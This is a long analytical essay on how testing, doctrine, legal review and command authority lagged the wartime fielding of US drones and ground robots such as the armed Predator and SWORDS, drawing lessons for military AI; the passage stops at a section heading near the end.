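# How doctrine, law and oversight lagged the fielding of military robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, and what that predicts for military AI

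## What was sent to war, and the checks that normally come first

During its wars in Afghanistan and Iraq in the 2000s, the United States came to rely on uncrewed machines. An unmanned aircraft system, or drone, is an aircraft without a crew, together with the control station, data links and operators it needs to fly. An unmanned ground vehicle, or ground robot, is a vehicle without a crew. In these wars, a soldier almost always steered it while watching its camera feed. Thousands of both went to the war zones, many of them still in development.

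Before armed forces use new equipment, engineers normally test it, lawyers review it, staff officers write manuals for it and instructors teach troops to use it. With drones and ground robots, some of these checks fell years behind, some lagged but caught up, and others stayed in place. This record matters now because the Pentagon, which fielded those robots, is fielding weapons that depend on artificial intelligence.

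### How many machines, and of what kind

In 2000 the US Department of Defense owned fewer than 50 unmanned aircraft. By October 2009 it owned more than 6,800, according to *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2010), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Of that total, more than 6,100 aircraft weighed 20 pounds or less. A typical one is the Raven, which a soldier launches by hand to see over the next hill. About a hundred more were slightly bigger, and the remaining 599 were larger still. More than half of those 599 were Shadows, reconnaissance drones that the Army and Marine Corps flew. The Air Force's Predators and Reapers, the missile-carrying aircraft most people associate with "drone war", numbered 175, or under 3 percent of the total. GAO left the small drones out of its review because they need few bases and little support, so most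 of its findings on planning and training concern the 599.

Flight hours grew as fast as purchases. Figures in GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2008), which again omit the smallest aircraft, add up to about 27,000 flight hours in fiscal year 2002 and about 258,500 in fiscal 2007. The Army overtook the Air Force in flight hours in 2005. For Predators and Reapers, planners preferred to count combat air patrols, or orbits. One patrol is a continuous 24-hour presence over an area, which several aircraft and crews take turns maintaining. The department's 2010 budget request sought funding for 50 patrols by fiscal 2011, nearly 300 percent more than in 2007.

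Many of these aircraft were at home or in training units. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2005) reports about 1,500 aircraft of more than ten types in the war zones in August 2005. Fewer than half of the systems had reached either full-rate production or "initial operating capability", the point at which a service declares a system ready for use. The rest were officially still in development.

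Ground robots are harder to count. The best series comes from *NDIA Briefing* (2007), a set of slides by the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office, the Pentagon office that supplied and repaired the robots. It lists 22 systems in 2003, 162 in 2004, 1,800 in 2005, 4,000 in 2006 and 5,000 in 2007. *Armed Robots Roam Iraq* (2007), from the trade publication StrategyPage, gives a similar estimate of more than 5,000 robots in Iraq and Afghanistan in August 2007, all but a handful of them unarmed.

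Other totals differ, partly because they measure different things. The defence reporter Sandra Erwin wrote that the Pentagon owned 6,000 robots, of which only 3,500 were in combat zones. The Department of Defense's *FY2009–2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2009) reports that more than 6,000 had been bought and deployed since the wars began, a running total that would include robots since destroyed by bombs. *Military embraces robot revolution* (2009), a press report from August of that year, put the number as high as 10,000. That looks too high for robots in use. An Army programme manager later put the Army's purchases over more than a decade at upwards of 7,000, according to *How many robots does it take?* (Aylward, 2018), an article in the Army's acquisition magazine. A fair estimate is between 3,500 and 5,000 robots in the war zones at the peak of the Iraq fighting, up from almost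 none four years earlier.

### How a remotely flown mission works

Army and Marine units mostly flew their drones by line of sight. The crew launched the aircraft near the troops it was supporting, controlled it by direct radio link from a station close by, and landed it there.

The Air Force spread the same job over two continents. GAO describes the arrangement for Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk, the last a large high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft:

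1. A launch crew in the theatre of war gets the aircraft off the ground, using a control station at the airfield.
2. A control station in the United States then takes over. A pilot there flies the aircraft and a sensor operator works its cameras and other sensors.
3. Their commands travel over ground circuits to a fixed relay site outside the continental United States, from there up to a satellite, and down to the aircraft. Video comes back by the same route, and troops near the target can also receive it directly.
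4. At the end of the mission the launch crew takes control again and lands the aircraft.

Remote operation was attractive because few people had to deploy. By 2008 nearly half of the Air Force's drone operations ran from one base, Creech in Nevada. But these operations depended on equipment far from the battlefield. In 2010 the Air Force still had no second relay site that could carry all its combat missions, and it did not expect to finish work on one before fiscal 2012.

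A Predator flown this way is remote-controlled. A person decides where it goes and whether it fires. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Hardly anything used in Iraq or Afghanistan could do this.

### The checks

Seven checks matter for what follows. Most of them should be complete, or at least well advanced, before a system goes to war.

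| Check | What it is | Who normally does it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | The official written account of how forces should fight and work together. Below it sit manuals of "tactics, techniques and procedures", which tell units how to use a given system. | The services and joint commands, drawing on experienced operators; before units depend on the system, with regular revisions afterwards. |
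| Training | Courses that qualify operators, and exercises in which they practise with the ground troops they will support. | The services; before deployment. |
| Test and evaluation | Trials that establish what a system can do, and how it fails, under realistic conditions. | The developer and the programme office first, then independent test agencies; before full production. |
| Safety certification | A formal finding that tests have covered a system's hazards to its own side and that the remaining risk is acceptable. | The service's engineering and safety authorities; before troops receive the system. |
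| Weapons legal review | A lawyer's examination of whether forces can use a weapon lawfully. | Military lawyers; before fielding. |
| Rules of engagement | Orders that set out when, against whom and on whose authority troops may use force. | Commanders, with legal advice; before an operation, with changes as it goes on. |
| Accident investigation | An inquiry into why a system crashed or hurt someone it should not have. | The service that operated it; after the event. |

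The two legal entries are easy to confuse. A weapons legal review covers the weapon in general and can clear it for service years before anyone fires it. Rules of engagement govern a particular campaign, and a commander can tighten them overnight without changing the weapon.

Accident investigation is the only check in the list that cannot happen in advance. But the military can decide beforehand which crashes require a formal board, and it can have investigators ready who know how the system works.

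The checks also depend on one another. GAO describes the written manuals as the foundation of training programmes and as the way planners and ground units learn what a drone can do for them. An out-of-date manual therefore tends to produce out-of-date training. The manuals in turn depend on testing, because the people who write procedures need to know how the machine fails.

### Urgent fielding and technology demonstrations

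The normal process for buying weapons is slow. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2002) put the average time to develop a product at 10 to 15 years. GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2010) reported that validating a requirement could take an average of up to 10 months, and that the budget process could take nearly two years from planning to the first spending. An army losing soldiers to roadside bombs could not wait that long, and drones and robots mostly reached the wars by two faster routes.

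Urgent fielding means bypassing the normal steps to buy and deploy equipment that troops request in wartime. Pentagon guidance from November 2004 defined an urgent operational need as one that, if left unfilled, could cost lives or prevent the success of a near-term mission. It set a target of 120 days or less for the most pressing cases. Before the wars, the Army received about 20 such requests a year, but between September 2006 and February 2010 its database recorded 21,864. Lieutenant Colonel David Jarvis, a Marine engineer officer, told Defense Media Network that all the robots the Marines had been using came in response to urgent needs statements.

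GAO's auditors traced these requests through seven stages. A unit in the field asks for something, the theatre command endorses the request, a higher command validates it, headquarters approves a solution, someone secures the funding, an office awards a contract, and the first items reach the troops. None of these stages is for testing, writing manuals or running courses, so any such work had to happen alongside the purchase or after it.

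Shortages of time and people explain more of what happened to the checks than legal waivers do. In the Air Force, for instance, the experts who would normally have rewritten the Predator manuals were busy flying the aircraft. In 2004 Congress gave the defence secretary power to have an official set aside laws, directives and regulations that stood in the way of equipment whose absence had already led to combat deaths. But GAO found that the secretary's office had used this rapid acquisition authority only four times since fiscal 2005, so it can explain very little.

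Some robots were fielded quickly with testing and manuals included. John Parmentola, who directed the Army's research laboratories, led a project to put an explosives detector called Fido on a PackBot, a small tracked robot. In an interview that Aylward reproduces, Parmentola says the team ignored the standard acquisition process but produced a prototype, tests and training manuals within 90 days of getting the money, then shipped four robots to Iraq. This is the recollection of the person in charge, and the project was tiny, but it suggests that a robot can be bought quickly and come with a finished manual when someone insists on both. Some testing also took place beyond this project. The U.S. Army's *Army speeds testing of robotic systems* lists the offices that bought robots for urgent requests among the customers of the Army's test command.

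The worse cases were those in which nobody checked a system after fielding it. Angel Fire, an airborne system for countering roadside bombs, stayed in the field for more than 18 months without meeting the need that had prompted it. The joint process had no formal way to tell the people who approved such purchases how they had turned out. Its rules were scattered across memos and an instruction from 2004 and 2005, which nobody had updated by 2010. The Department of Defense issued *DoDD 5000.71* (2012), a directive on urgent needs, in August 2012, after US combat forces had left Iraq.

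A technology demonstration starts with an invention rather than a request. The Pentagon set up its Advanced Concept Technology Demonstration programme in 1994. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisition* (1998), the department builds a few prototypes from technology that is supposed to be mature, and lets military users try them in realistic conditions for two to four years. The users then judge whether the prototypes have "military utility". If they do, the department can buy more through the normal process, or the unit can keep the leftover prototypes, with money to run them for two more years.

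The users judge military utility, which means roughly whether a system would be useful to have. That does not cover "suitability", the testers' term for whether a system is reliable, maintainable, supportable and safe, and the leftover prototypes had not been independently tested for it. Predator was the first of these projects to go into production, and the department decided to produce it before finishing development and testing. The Pentagon's test office had looked at the demonstration and reported deficiencies in mission reliability, documentation and pilot training. It also noted that the demonstration had not been designed to evaluate survivability or how accurately the aircraft located targets.

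GAO's 2002 review did find that 21 of the 24 demonstration projects it examined had delivered at least some useful technology, including Predator and Global Hawk, in two to six years instead of 10 to 15. But the programme relied on advice and suggestions rather than the formal directives used in normal acquisition, and plans for crews, bases and maintenance are part of the formal process. Most of the Air Force's drone programmes began as demonstrations and joined that process later, and as of 2010 they still did not have complete versions of these plans.

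### Lag, and what it can prove

Lag here means the time between a system's first use in war and when the matching rule, course, review or investigation practice was in place. If a drone first flies in combat in 2002 and its crews get a manual in 2006, the manual has a lag of four years. According to Parmentola, the training manual for Fido had no lag.

The measure of lag is simple, but its start and end dates can be hard to fix. Predator prototypes flew over Bosnia in 1995 and 1996, according to GAO, so a lag counted from then is about six years longer than one counted from Afghanistan. The end date can be unclear because a manual may exist in draft on one squadron's computers well before anyone else can read it.

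A late rule is not by itself proof of harm. The same GAO reports that criticize missing plans also describe much success. In 2004 an Army Hunter drone found an anti-aircraft gun that had been firing at coalition aircraft, an Air Force Predator attacked it with a missile, and within minutes the Hunter returned to inspect the damage. Delay also put soldiers at risk. The Department of Defense roadmap names improvised bombs as the leading cause of coalition casualties in Iraq, and if a robot had been held back until its manual was perfect, a soldier would have had to walk up to the device instead.

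The successes are hard to weigh, however, because the department sent drones to war before deciding how to measure their performance in joint operations. Work on such measures began only in May 2005, according to GAO. For the early years, it is much easier to document that the checks came late than to show that the delay did harm. Showing harm requires other evidence, such as a crash report that traces the loss of an aircraft to something its crew had never been taught.

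## Arming the Predator, 1994 to 2002

The Predator first flew on 3 July 1994 as a Pentagon technology demonstration. It was a light, piston-engined aircraft that carried cameras and cruised at 80 knots. Seven years later, on the first night of the war in Afghanistan, a crew in Virginia used one to fire a missile at a vehicle outside Kandahar. The Pentagon's test office had just reported that the unarmed version fell short of its requirements, and it had seen no results for the armed one. That night, the agencies involved also clashed over who could order a shot. Legal checks were more effective, and had twice stopped work on the armed aircraft before it went to war.

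Whittle's *Predator's Big Safari* (2011) reconstructs the arming almost week by week. The paper, published by an institute that the Air Force Association founded, relies heavily on interviews with the people who did the work and treats the result as an Air Force triumph. Its dates, many of them from internal briefings and memos, are more useful than its judgements.

### From demonstration to squadron

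Predator prototypes reached Bosnia within 18 months of the programme's start, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2005). The formal steps came afterwards. The defence secretary chose the Air Force to operate the aircraft in April 1996, and the Air Force approved its written requirements in July 1997. The first production-standard system with technical manuals arrived in April 2000, and the first full operational test took place that October.

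The last three dates come from the *Annual Report FY2001* (2002) of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office judges independently of the services whether weapons work in realistic conditions. By the time the office reported, the Air Force had bought all 12 systems it planned, each with four aircraft and a control station.

In 1998 Big Safari took over buying and modifying Predators. This Air Force office had been adapting aircraft for special and often secret purposes since the 1950s, and it was largely exempt from the usual sequence of requirements studies, staged development and operational testing. Its staff aimed for what they called "the 80 percent solution".

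Big Safari took its first step towards an armed Predator during the 1999 Kosovo war. Controllers in Italy could see Serb vehicles on Predator video but struggled to describe their positions to pilots. On 14 April the Air Force gave Big Safari three weeks to fit a laser designator, which marks a target with a spot of laser light so that other aircraft can bomb it. The team borrowed a turret that the Navy was buying for its helicopters and flew it successfully on 4 May, a day early. Then the Predator's front landing gear collapsed on the runway and wrecked the turret. On 12 May a second aircraft marked targets for four bombs, of which three hit and one malfunctioned.

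Air Combat Command, which flew the Air Force's Predators, would not take responsibility for the two aircraft modified with laser turrets. It had already hesitated to send the newest unmodified Predators to Kosovo because the manufacturer had not delivered their manuals. So Big Safari kept the modified aircraft on its own books, borrowed crews and shipped everything to Bosnia, where the team tested the laser on flights it logged as training. On 2 June a Predator marked one building for an attack aircraft, which bombed it. Serbia agreed to peace terms the next day. After the Predators returned to Nevada, Air Combat Command removed the laser turrets because no official requirement called for them.

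That followed the rules, but it also discarded something that had just worked in combat. This may explain why some of the same officers had so little patience with the formal process a year later.

### Hellfire and the INF Treaty

An Air Force squadron launched a Maverick missile from a Firebee drone in December 1971, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*, but the service lost interest in arming drones when American involvement in Vietnam ended. General John Jumper, who had commanded US air forces in Europe during the Kosovo war, took over Air Combat Command in early 2000 and was furious to learn what it had done with the laser turrets. On 21 June 2000 he ordered Big Safari to arm the Predator with the Hellfire, a 100-pound Army anti-tank missile that helicopters carried. Whittle thinks the hurry came from the White House, which wanted a way to capture or kill Osama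 bin Laden.

In July the programme's managers offered Jumper a three-month effort with "high technical risk" or a nine-month one with medium risk. The faster option would also disrupt plans for the Predator's operational test. The president of General Atomics, which made the aircraft, told Jumper privately that two months and $2 million would be enough. Jumper approved $3 million and told the team to do both.

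The engineers had to find out whether the missile's exhaust would damage the aircraft or throw it into a spin, and whether the wing would hold. They also had to adapt software the Army used for launches below 2,000 feet to work on a drone that normally flew at about 15,000 feet. They could do much of this by calculation, but could not modify an aircraft because two legal questions were still open.

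One was about money. The Air Force needed approval from Congress for a "new start", a programme change not mentioned in earlier budget documents. Members of Congress had severely criticised the Air Force in 1999 for failing to get such approvals. On 30 August a legal opinion from within the Air Force forbade all hands-on work until the approval came, and the project stopped for ten days. Congressional leaders consented on 21 September.

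The other question was whether an armed Predator was a banned missile. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty defines a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays aloft by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and the ban covers those that deliver weapons. Read literally, that could include an armed Predator, since it takes off from the ground. The obvious reply is that a Predator releases its missile and returns to base.

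The decision belonged to the Compliance Review Group, a Pentagon committee that checks new weapons against arms control treaties. Big Safari could not attach a missile to a complete aircraft until the committee ruled, so the engineers took the wings off a Predator and propped them on sawhorses. They mounted a launcher and a test missile on one wing and ran wires to the flight computer in the separate fuselage. By 17 October they had done everything they could without a ruling. On 22 December the committee decided that an armed Predator was not a ground-launched cruise missile.

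The treaty question had held the project up for nine and a half weeks. The delay mattered because that September, unarmed Predators over Afghanistan had twice filmed a man whom analysts believed to be bin Laden. But it probably set the project back by less than the full nine and a half weeks, because the new turret combining cameras and laser was not due until mid-December and was still not ready in late January.

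Testing then moved fast. On 23 January 2001 the team chained a Predator to a concrete pad on a small mountain at China Lake, California, and fired an inert Hellfire into a tank three miles away. With the Predator in flight, the team fired another inert missile on 16 February and a live one on 21 February, from 2,000 feet. By the end of May it had raised the launch altitude to 15,000 feet.

These shots showed that the aircraft could survive a launch and that the missile could hit a tank. The CIA also wanted to know whether the missile would kill a man inside a house, so it paid for an adobe test building at China Lake. In early tests, the Hellfire punched through the wall and burrowed into the ground because its charge was meant to pierce armour, and anyone not very close to the blast would probably have lived. The builders had made the house too sturdy, which makes the result less clear,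 but the team began asking the Army about a version that would scatter fragments. In this case, testing exposed a mismatch between weapon and target before anyone had used the weapon in war.

### Moving the crew out of Germany

For the flights over Afghanistan in September 2000, the crew had worked more than 3,000 miles from the aircraft, in a country that Whittle's 2011 paper does not name. The control station had to be within the beam of a suitable satellite. Whittle later wrote in Breaking Defense that the site was Ramstein Air Base in Germany, and that the station had to move so that a crew would fire from American rather than German soil.

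In a missile strike controlled from Ramstein, the United States would have been killing someone from German soil. The 2011 paper mentions only "a host of reasons" for keeping the station out of a third country, so it is unclear how much of the obstacle was a legal duty to get German consent and how much was reluctance to ask.

Either way, the constraint changed the design. A scientist who consulted for Big Safari devised the relay by satellite and ground cable that the Air Force later used to fly Predators from Nevada, though other experts insisted it would never work. The signal still came down at an antenna in Europe before it crossed the Atlantic, so the constraint moved the people who fired the missile but left part of the equipment abroad.

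All three constraints took effect before the first shot because the project could not proceed until they were addressed. The Pentagon's testers had no comparable power to stop it.

### The test office's verdict

The operational test of October 2000 ended with a simulated deployment in Nevada and seven days of continuous operations. DOT&E concluded that the Predator was "not operationally effective or suitable", and sent its full report to Congress in September 2001. Some of the shortfalls were large:

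- The Air Force required the system to keep an aircraft on station 75 percent of the time at a range of 400 nautical miles. The test data suggested about 60 percent, and only with handover procedures so confusing that the local commander banned them shortly afterwards.
- The aircraft located targets with about twice the permitted error.
- Crews were supposed to fly missions of at least 20 hours, but the aircraft needed preventive maintenance every 19.4 hours on average.
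- Bad weather grounded the system three times. Together with a day's lost access to the test range, this cut flying to nearly half of what the testers had planned.

The Air Force's own testers agreed with DOT&E about the faults but thought they mattered less, and called the Predator effective, "but not without limitations and difficulties". DOT&E gave most weight to the Air Force's written requirements. It attributed the aircraft's apparent success in the field to commanders who kept it within its known limits and crews who invented workarounds, many of them cumbersome.

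That explanation is convincing, so the verdict does not show that deploying the Predator was wrong. A Pentagon briefing of 31 October 2001, published by the Federation of American Scientists, described such drones as "attritable", meaning that commanders could accept losing some, especially when the alternative was losing a crew. The Pentagon acknowledged losing about 20 Predators, according to *The Little Predator That Could* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

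The Air Force's handling of the missile is harder to defend. In February 2002, DOT&E reported that the Air Force had maintained the Hellfire work was "experimental only", and that the test office had received neither the results nor any plan to buy the weapon. An armed Predator had fired the missile in combat four months earlier, and on 12 December 2001 Jumper, by then the Air Force's chief of staff, had approved a requirement to fit Hellfires to every Predator. The report covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2001, which may explain some of the mismatch. Even so, the independent testers had no part in evaluating the armed aircraft before its first use.

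### Who could order a shot

In the summer of 2001, crews were still working out tactics for the armed Predator. On 4 September, President George W. Bush's officials were still divided over whether the CIA could legally use it. Three days after the attacks of 11 September, a Big Safari team was in Uzbekistan with three armed Predators, which it soon began flying from a control station in the CIA's parking lot.

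According to Whittle's *How We Missed Mullah Omar* (2014), an Air Force captain and a sergeant were at the controls on 7 October, the first night of the war. They were flying the mission for the CIA, while Army General Tommy Franks of US Central Command ran the war and two Air Force generals directed the air campaign from Saudi Arabia. The crew followed the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, from Kandahar to a compound in the countryside. Their missile destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men, whom the Americans assumed to be bodyguards, but Omar escaped.

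Accounts differ on who gave the order to fire. Whittle's 2011 paper says that Franks did. The Independent, relaying a magazine report, said that the CIA lacked the authority to fire and had to refer the sighting to Central Command. By then Omar was inside a building. Franks cited a legal obstacle to attacking it, and the Predator was ordered to hit the vehicles parked outside instead. The Intercept (2015), summarising a history of drone warfare by Chris Woods, reported that nobody is sure who ordered the strike, because the CIA, the Air Force, Central Command and the White House gave conflicting orders.

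Two generals in Saudi Arabia, Chuck Wald and Dave Deptula, were supposed to be coordinating the entire air war. Deptula recalled swearing and asking who had done it. According to *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike*, the general in charge of the airstrikes was ready to threaten to call off the opening campaign unless he got control of the CIA's Predator.

Lieutenant Colonel Cameron Pringle, reviewing Whittle's later book on the Predator, treats the episode as a failure of unity of command, the principle that one commander should direct a given force. He faults senior leaders for not adapting to the technology. One new difficulty was that the Predator's video went to several headquarters at once, including the White House, so people who would once have read about a strike afterwards could watch the target and try to intervene. The government had not settled who could tell the crew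 to launch a Hellfire, even though the Air Force had spent months establishing that the missile would leave the wing safely.

A year later the Air Force added Stinger anti-aircraft missiles to the Predator. Iraqi fighters had begun attacking Predators that patrolled the no-fly zones, and Jumper wanted to frighten them off. Big Safari placed the contract on 25 September 2002. The team test-fired eight Stingers at heated stove burners with poor results, but the system was in Kuwait 56 days after the contract. On 23 December an Iraqi MiG-25 shot down a Predator that had fired a Stinger at it and missed widely. Jumper later said that everyone had known the chances of a hit were tiny, and that the missiles were meant as a deterrent. No Iraqi fighter attacked a Predator again before the invasion. Because the Predator had no pilot aboard, the Air Force could risk the aircraft on a weapon that it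 did not expect to hit its target.

### What GAO concluded about buying early

In 2005 and 2006 GAO compared the Predator with Global Hawk, a larger reconnaissance drone that had also begun as a demonstration. Both programs had started well. The first Global Hawks flew in Afghanistan and Iraq, and in March 2001 the Air Force adopted a cautious plan to buy aircraft much like the demonstrators and improve them gradually.

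In 2002 the Pentagon restructured that plan twice to get a bigger aircraft with more advanced sensors sooner. Development costs tripled. GAO found that the Air Force intended to invest in almost half of the new fleet before a production model had flown, and recommended limiting the first purchases, but the Air Force disagreed. GAO reported that by April 2006 the programme had dropped or deferred some required capabilities, operational tests had revealed performance problems, and a fourth restructuring was under way.

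In 2002 the Air Force began buying the larger Predator B, later called the Reaper, in much the same way, with development and production overlapping. It then split the work into three increments, cut the number it would buy each year and allowed four more years for development. Cost growth and delays stayed relatively minor.

GAO therefore thought the trouble began after the fast demonstrations, when senior officials stopped paying close attention and the services added requirements and rushed into production before the technology and design were firm. DOT&E's complaint about the original Predator fits this view. Operational assessments between 1995 and 2000 had identified key shortfalls, but developers left many of them uncorrected, and they reappeared in the formal test. GAO rated the Predator a success based mainly on cost, schedule and usefulness in combat, while DOT&E failed it for not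 meeting its specification.

### The lag for each check

Unarmed Predator prototypes went to Bosnia in 1995, and an armed Predator first fired in combat on 7 October 2001.

| Check | What happened, and when | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Manuals and tactics | First production-standard system with technical manuals: April 2000. Tactics for the armed version: still in development in summer 2001. | About five years for the unarmed aircraft's manuals |
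| Operational test, unarmed | October 2000; unfavourable report to Congress in September 2001 | About five years |
| Operational test, armed | Developers' firings from January to May 2001; no results to DOT&E by its February 2002 report | Still open four months after first use |
| Safety certification | Exhaust and wing analysis in 2000, first test launch in January 2001; date of any formal certificate not established | Unknown |
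| Arms control review | 22 December 2000 | None: more than nine months early |
| Weapons legal review | Hellfire already in service on helicopters; date of any separate review for the Predator not established | Unknown |
| Authority to fire | Officials divided on 4 September 2001; commanders in dispute on 7 October | Unsettled at first use |
| Formal requirement for an armed fleet | 12 December 2001 | 66 days |
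| Initial operating capability | 1 March 2005 | About ten years from Bosnia; nearly three and a half from the first strike |

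## Ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan: bomb disposal and the armed SWORDS

Most ground robots also reached the wars through urgent requests, but the Army treated unarmed and armed ones differently. It bought thousands of unarmed robots for bomb disposal and left much of the doctrine and training for later. Its first armed ground robot, a tracked machine gun called SWORDS, went through more than 1,100 hours of safety testing. The Army sent three to Iraq in 2007, and none fired in combat.

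### Buying the bomb-disposal robots

Two popular models were PackBot and TALON. PackBot, made by the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, had been in Afghanistan since 2002. According to Aylward, it began as a tracked base with a camera and an extendable arm, which let operators see around corners and into caves. TALON, made by a small Massachusetts firm called Foster-Miller, was somewhat larger than PackBot.

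In June 2004 the Pentagon had about 70 robots on explosives duty in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to Route Fifty's *Robots pressed into defense duties* (2004), Central Command had asked for 163 more, and the Pentagon was preparing to spend $18 million on them, or about $110,000 each. The official in charge planned to let soldiers try five models and then keep one or two.

No single manufacturer could build enough robots, so five built them, in several configurations, according to the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office. Rush orders for PackBot and TALON followed in spring 2005. By that June the four services wanted a combined 960 robots, a target they later far exceeded, according to Defense Industry Daily's *RadioShack Replaced*. By the time more than 5,000 robots were in the war zones, troops were using about 20 types, the largest of them six-ton mine-clearing machines, according to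 *U.S. Robots Surge Onto the Battlefield*, an article from AFCEA, a military communications association. The article also describes a $286 million contract for up to 3,000 improved PackBots, the first 101 of which went out to meet an urgent requirement.

The variety of robots meant that a soldier who had learned to drive one had to start again after moving to a unit with another. Manufacturers also owned much of the software. In October 2017, more than 13 years after the Pentagon first planned to reduce the number of models, the Army awarded a contract for a medium-sized robot to replace the TALON. The contract was part of a plan to replace much of the collection with three standard models.

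### Repairing them and teaching soldiers to use them

The few robots in Afghanistan in 2003 had no support, according to the project office. By 2007 a workshop at Camp Victory in Baghdad worked to a four-hour standard so that no team would have to approach a bomb without a robot. *Saving Robots to Save Battlefield Lives* (Trevino, 2007) describes technicians there building working robots from the parts of wrecked ones, which the shop's manager said they could do as long as they had the plate with the serial number. The project office counted 16,000 repairs in Iraq in 2006, when the whole fleet was about 4,000 robots, so the average robot needed repair at least four times that year.

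Reservists, regular troops and contractors maintained the robots in workshops outside the normal Army structure. Jaczkowski (2010), in *Advanced Planning Briefing to Industry*, lists 23 service members and 12 civilians looking after more than 2,750 robots in Iraq and Afghanistan. Nine years after PackBot went to Afghanistan, the Army still lacked adequate maintenance doctrine for robots and had no designated job specialty for the people who supported them, according to the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office's *Unmanned Ground Systems Roadmap* (2011).

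Some soldiers learned to operate the robots only after they had deployed. The U.S. Army's *Caveman teaches robotics to troops in Iraq* describes an instructor who taught two-day classes at four repair shops there. He taught about 14 people at a time and about 150 in all. Duane Gotvald, the project office's deputy manager, told AFCEA that the office's training dealt mainly with what a system could do. The Army's Training and Doctrine Command was responsible for mission doctrine, and the office was helping to write it.

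The Robotic Systems Joint Project Office acknowledged in its 2011 roadmap that combat units could not properly plan and run their own training with robots against roadside bombs. It blamed short periods at home, staff turnover and the number of unfamiliar devices. The office was still trying to make robot training a mandatory part of preparing to deploy. By July 2012, seven months after American troops left Iraq, its instructors had taught more than 6,000 soldiers and Marines, and it was opening training sites at bases across the United States, according to its *Unmanned Ground Systems Roadmap Addendum* (2012).

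The Army nearly lost the robots too. Emergency war funds had paid for most of them, and only two types had become "programs of record", which have a formal requirement and a place in the Army's structure. In March 2012 a senior general had to order the Army to keep selected models once the fighting in Afghanistan ended.

### How strong is the evidence that they saved lives?

Major Stephen Mufuka, who managed the Baghdad workshop, told Trevino that bomb technicians once had to inspect a device in person but now sent a robot. According to the project office, robots went on 30,000 missions in Iraq in 2006, and teams found and cleared 11,100 bombs. The standard procedure was to send a robot first, and technicians put on a bomb suit only where the terrain kept the robot out.

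The Pentagon's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* reports that ground robots had responded to more than 11,000 bomb incidents by October 2006. This figure may well be the same count, worded more loosely, so it adds little independent support.

Both figures come from the department that bought the robots, and they measure work done rather than deaths avoided. The closest measure of lives saved is the 150 robots destroyed in Iraq that year, but a lost robot did not necessarily spare a person. An officer at the workshop said insurgents shot at robots because they knew the machines were effective. A technician on foot might also have stayed further back or blown the bomb up from a distance. However, some of the 16,000 repairs presumably followed blasts that would have killed someone. A proper estimate would compare casualties among bomb-disposal teams with and without robots, and allow for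 changes in the number and type of bombs.

The robots still very likely saved lives, because without them a person would have had to walk up to many of those 11,100 bombs. Any figure for how many lives they saved would be a guess.

The weak training and missing manuals also did less visible damage with bomb-disposal robots than they might have with armed ones. Bomb-disposal robots had faults, including radio links that were vulnerable to the jammers American forces used to block the signals that set off bombs. But when an unarmed robot stopped responding, the usual result was a delay or a lost machine, whereas a faulty robot with a machine gun could kill nearby soldiers.

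### Building and certifying SWORDS

SWORDS was a TALON carrying an M249 light machine gun and about 350 rounds. A soldier drove, aimed and fired it from a terminal, so it would not have counted as an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. StrategyPage's *The Cylons Among Us* (2007) puts its cost at about $200,000 and attributes part of that to extra safety systems and the testing they needed.

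In January 2005, the Army was preparing to send 18 armed SWORDS robots to Iraq that March or April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. It sent only three, and not until June 2007.

During development, SWORDS robots moved three times without a command from the operator, according to Foster-Miller spokeswoman Cynthia Black in Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe*. A loose wire caused one movement and a broken solder joint caused another. In the third, a motor burnt out and the robot slid backwards down a hill. The company double-soldered the joints and added redundant circuits to make it less likely that a single bad connection would set the robot moving, but it could do little about a motor burning out on a slope. Black said all three incidents happened before the robot's safety certification, which Engadget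 dates to 2006.

The Army ran SWORDS for 1,111 hours at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. Purdy (2008), in *Ground Robotics Test and Evaluation*, a briefing by the Pentagon's director of ground robotics, lists the changes that engineers made purely for safety:

- The operator had to go through more steps to fire.
- The operator could use the robot only at ranges where the vehicle was directly in view.
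- The gun could not fire while the operator was driving the robot.
- If the radio link dropped and came back, the operator had to repeat the arming and firing sequence, even if the gun had been ready before.
- The vehicle had a kill switch.

The final safety tests included all of these. The redundant circuits dealt with two known faults, while most of the changes on Purdy's list would limit the harm from unforeseen ones. For instance, a robot that lost its signal with the gun armed could not reconnect ready to fire at whatever was now in front of it.

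Purdy says that most of the changes slightly degraded performance. The line-of-sight rule, which required the operator to keep the robot in view, probably degraded it more. The obvious use for an armed robot in a city was to go around a corner or into a building ahead of the troops, and the rule largely prevented this. SWORDS had therefore lost some of its value before it left the United States.

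### Behind sandbags in Iraq

In Iraq the robots also lost their mobility. Robert Quinn, who ran the TALON business at Foster-Miller, told National Defense magazine that senior Army leaders were uneasy about sending them on combat missions and had them placed in fixed positions. "Why not just put it on a tripod," he asked (Magnuson, *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*). Quinn had robots to sell, and StrategyPage reports that the official announcement had described SWORDS as an armed sentry from the start. But a sentry can be mobile, and these robots were weighed down with sandbags.

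Quinn described a circular problem in which the Army had no tactics, techniques and procedures for armed ground robots and could not work them out until it had enough robots to train with. Soldiers had learned to use bomb-disposal robots on the job, and the manuals could be written afterward, but commanders would not let them learn that way on a robot armed with a machine gun.

Kevin Fahey, the Army official above the programme, said instead that the use of SWORDS was halted over technical concerns after the turret moved without a command. The gun had never fired by itself, but "everybody lost confidence in it". Fahey blamed the urgent request for rushing development without thorough engineering. His account is consistent with the long safety tests, since testers can find and patch faults in a rushed design.

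### The story that the robots turned on soldiers

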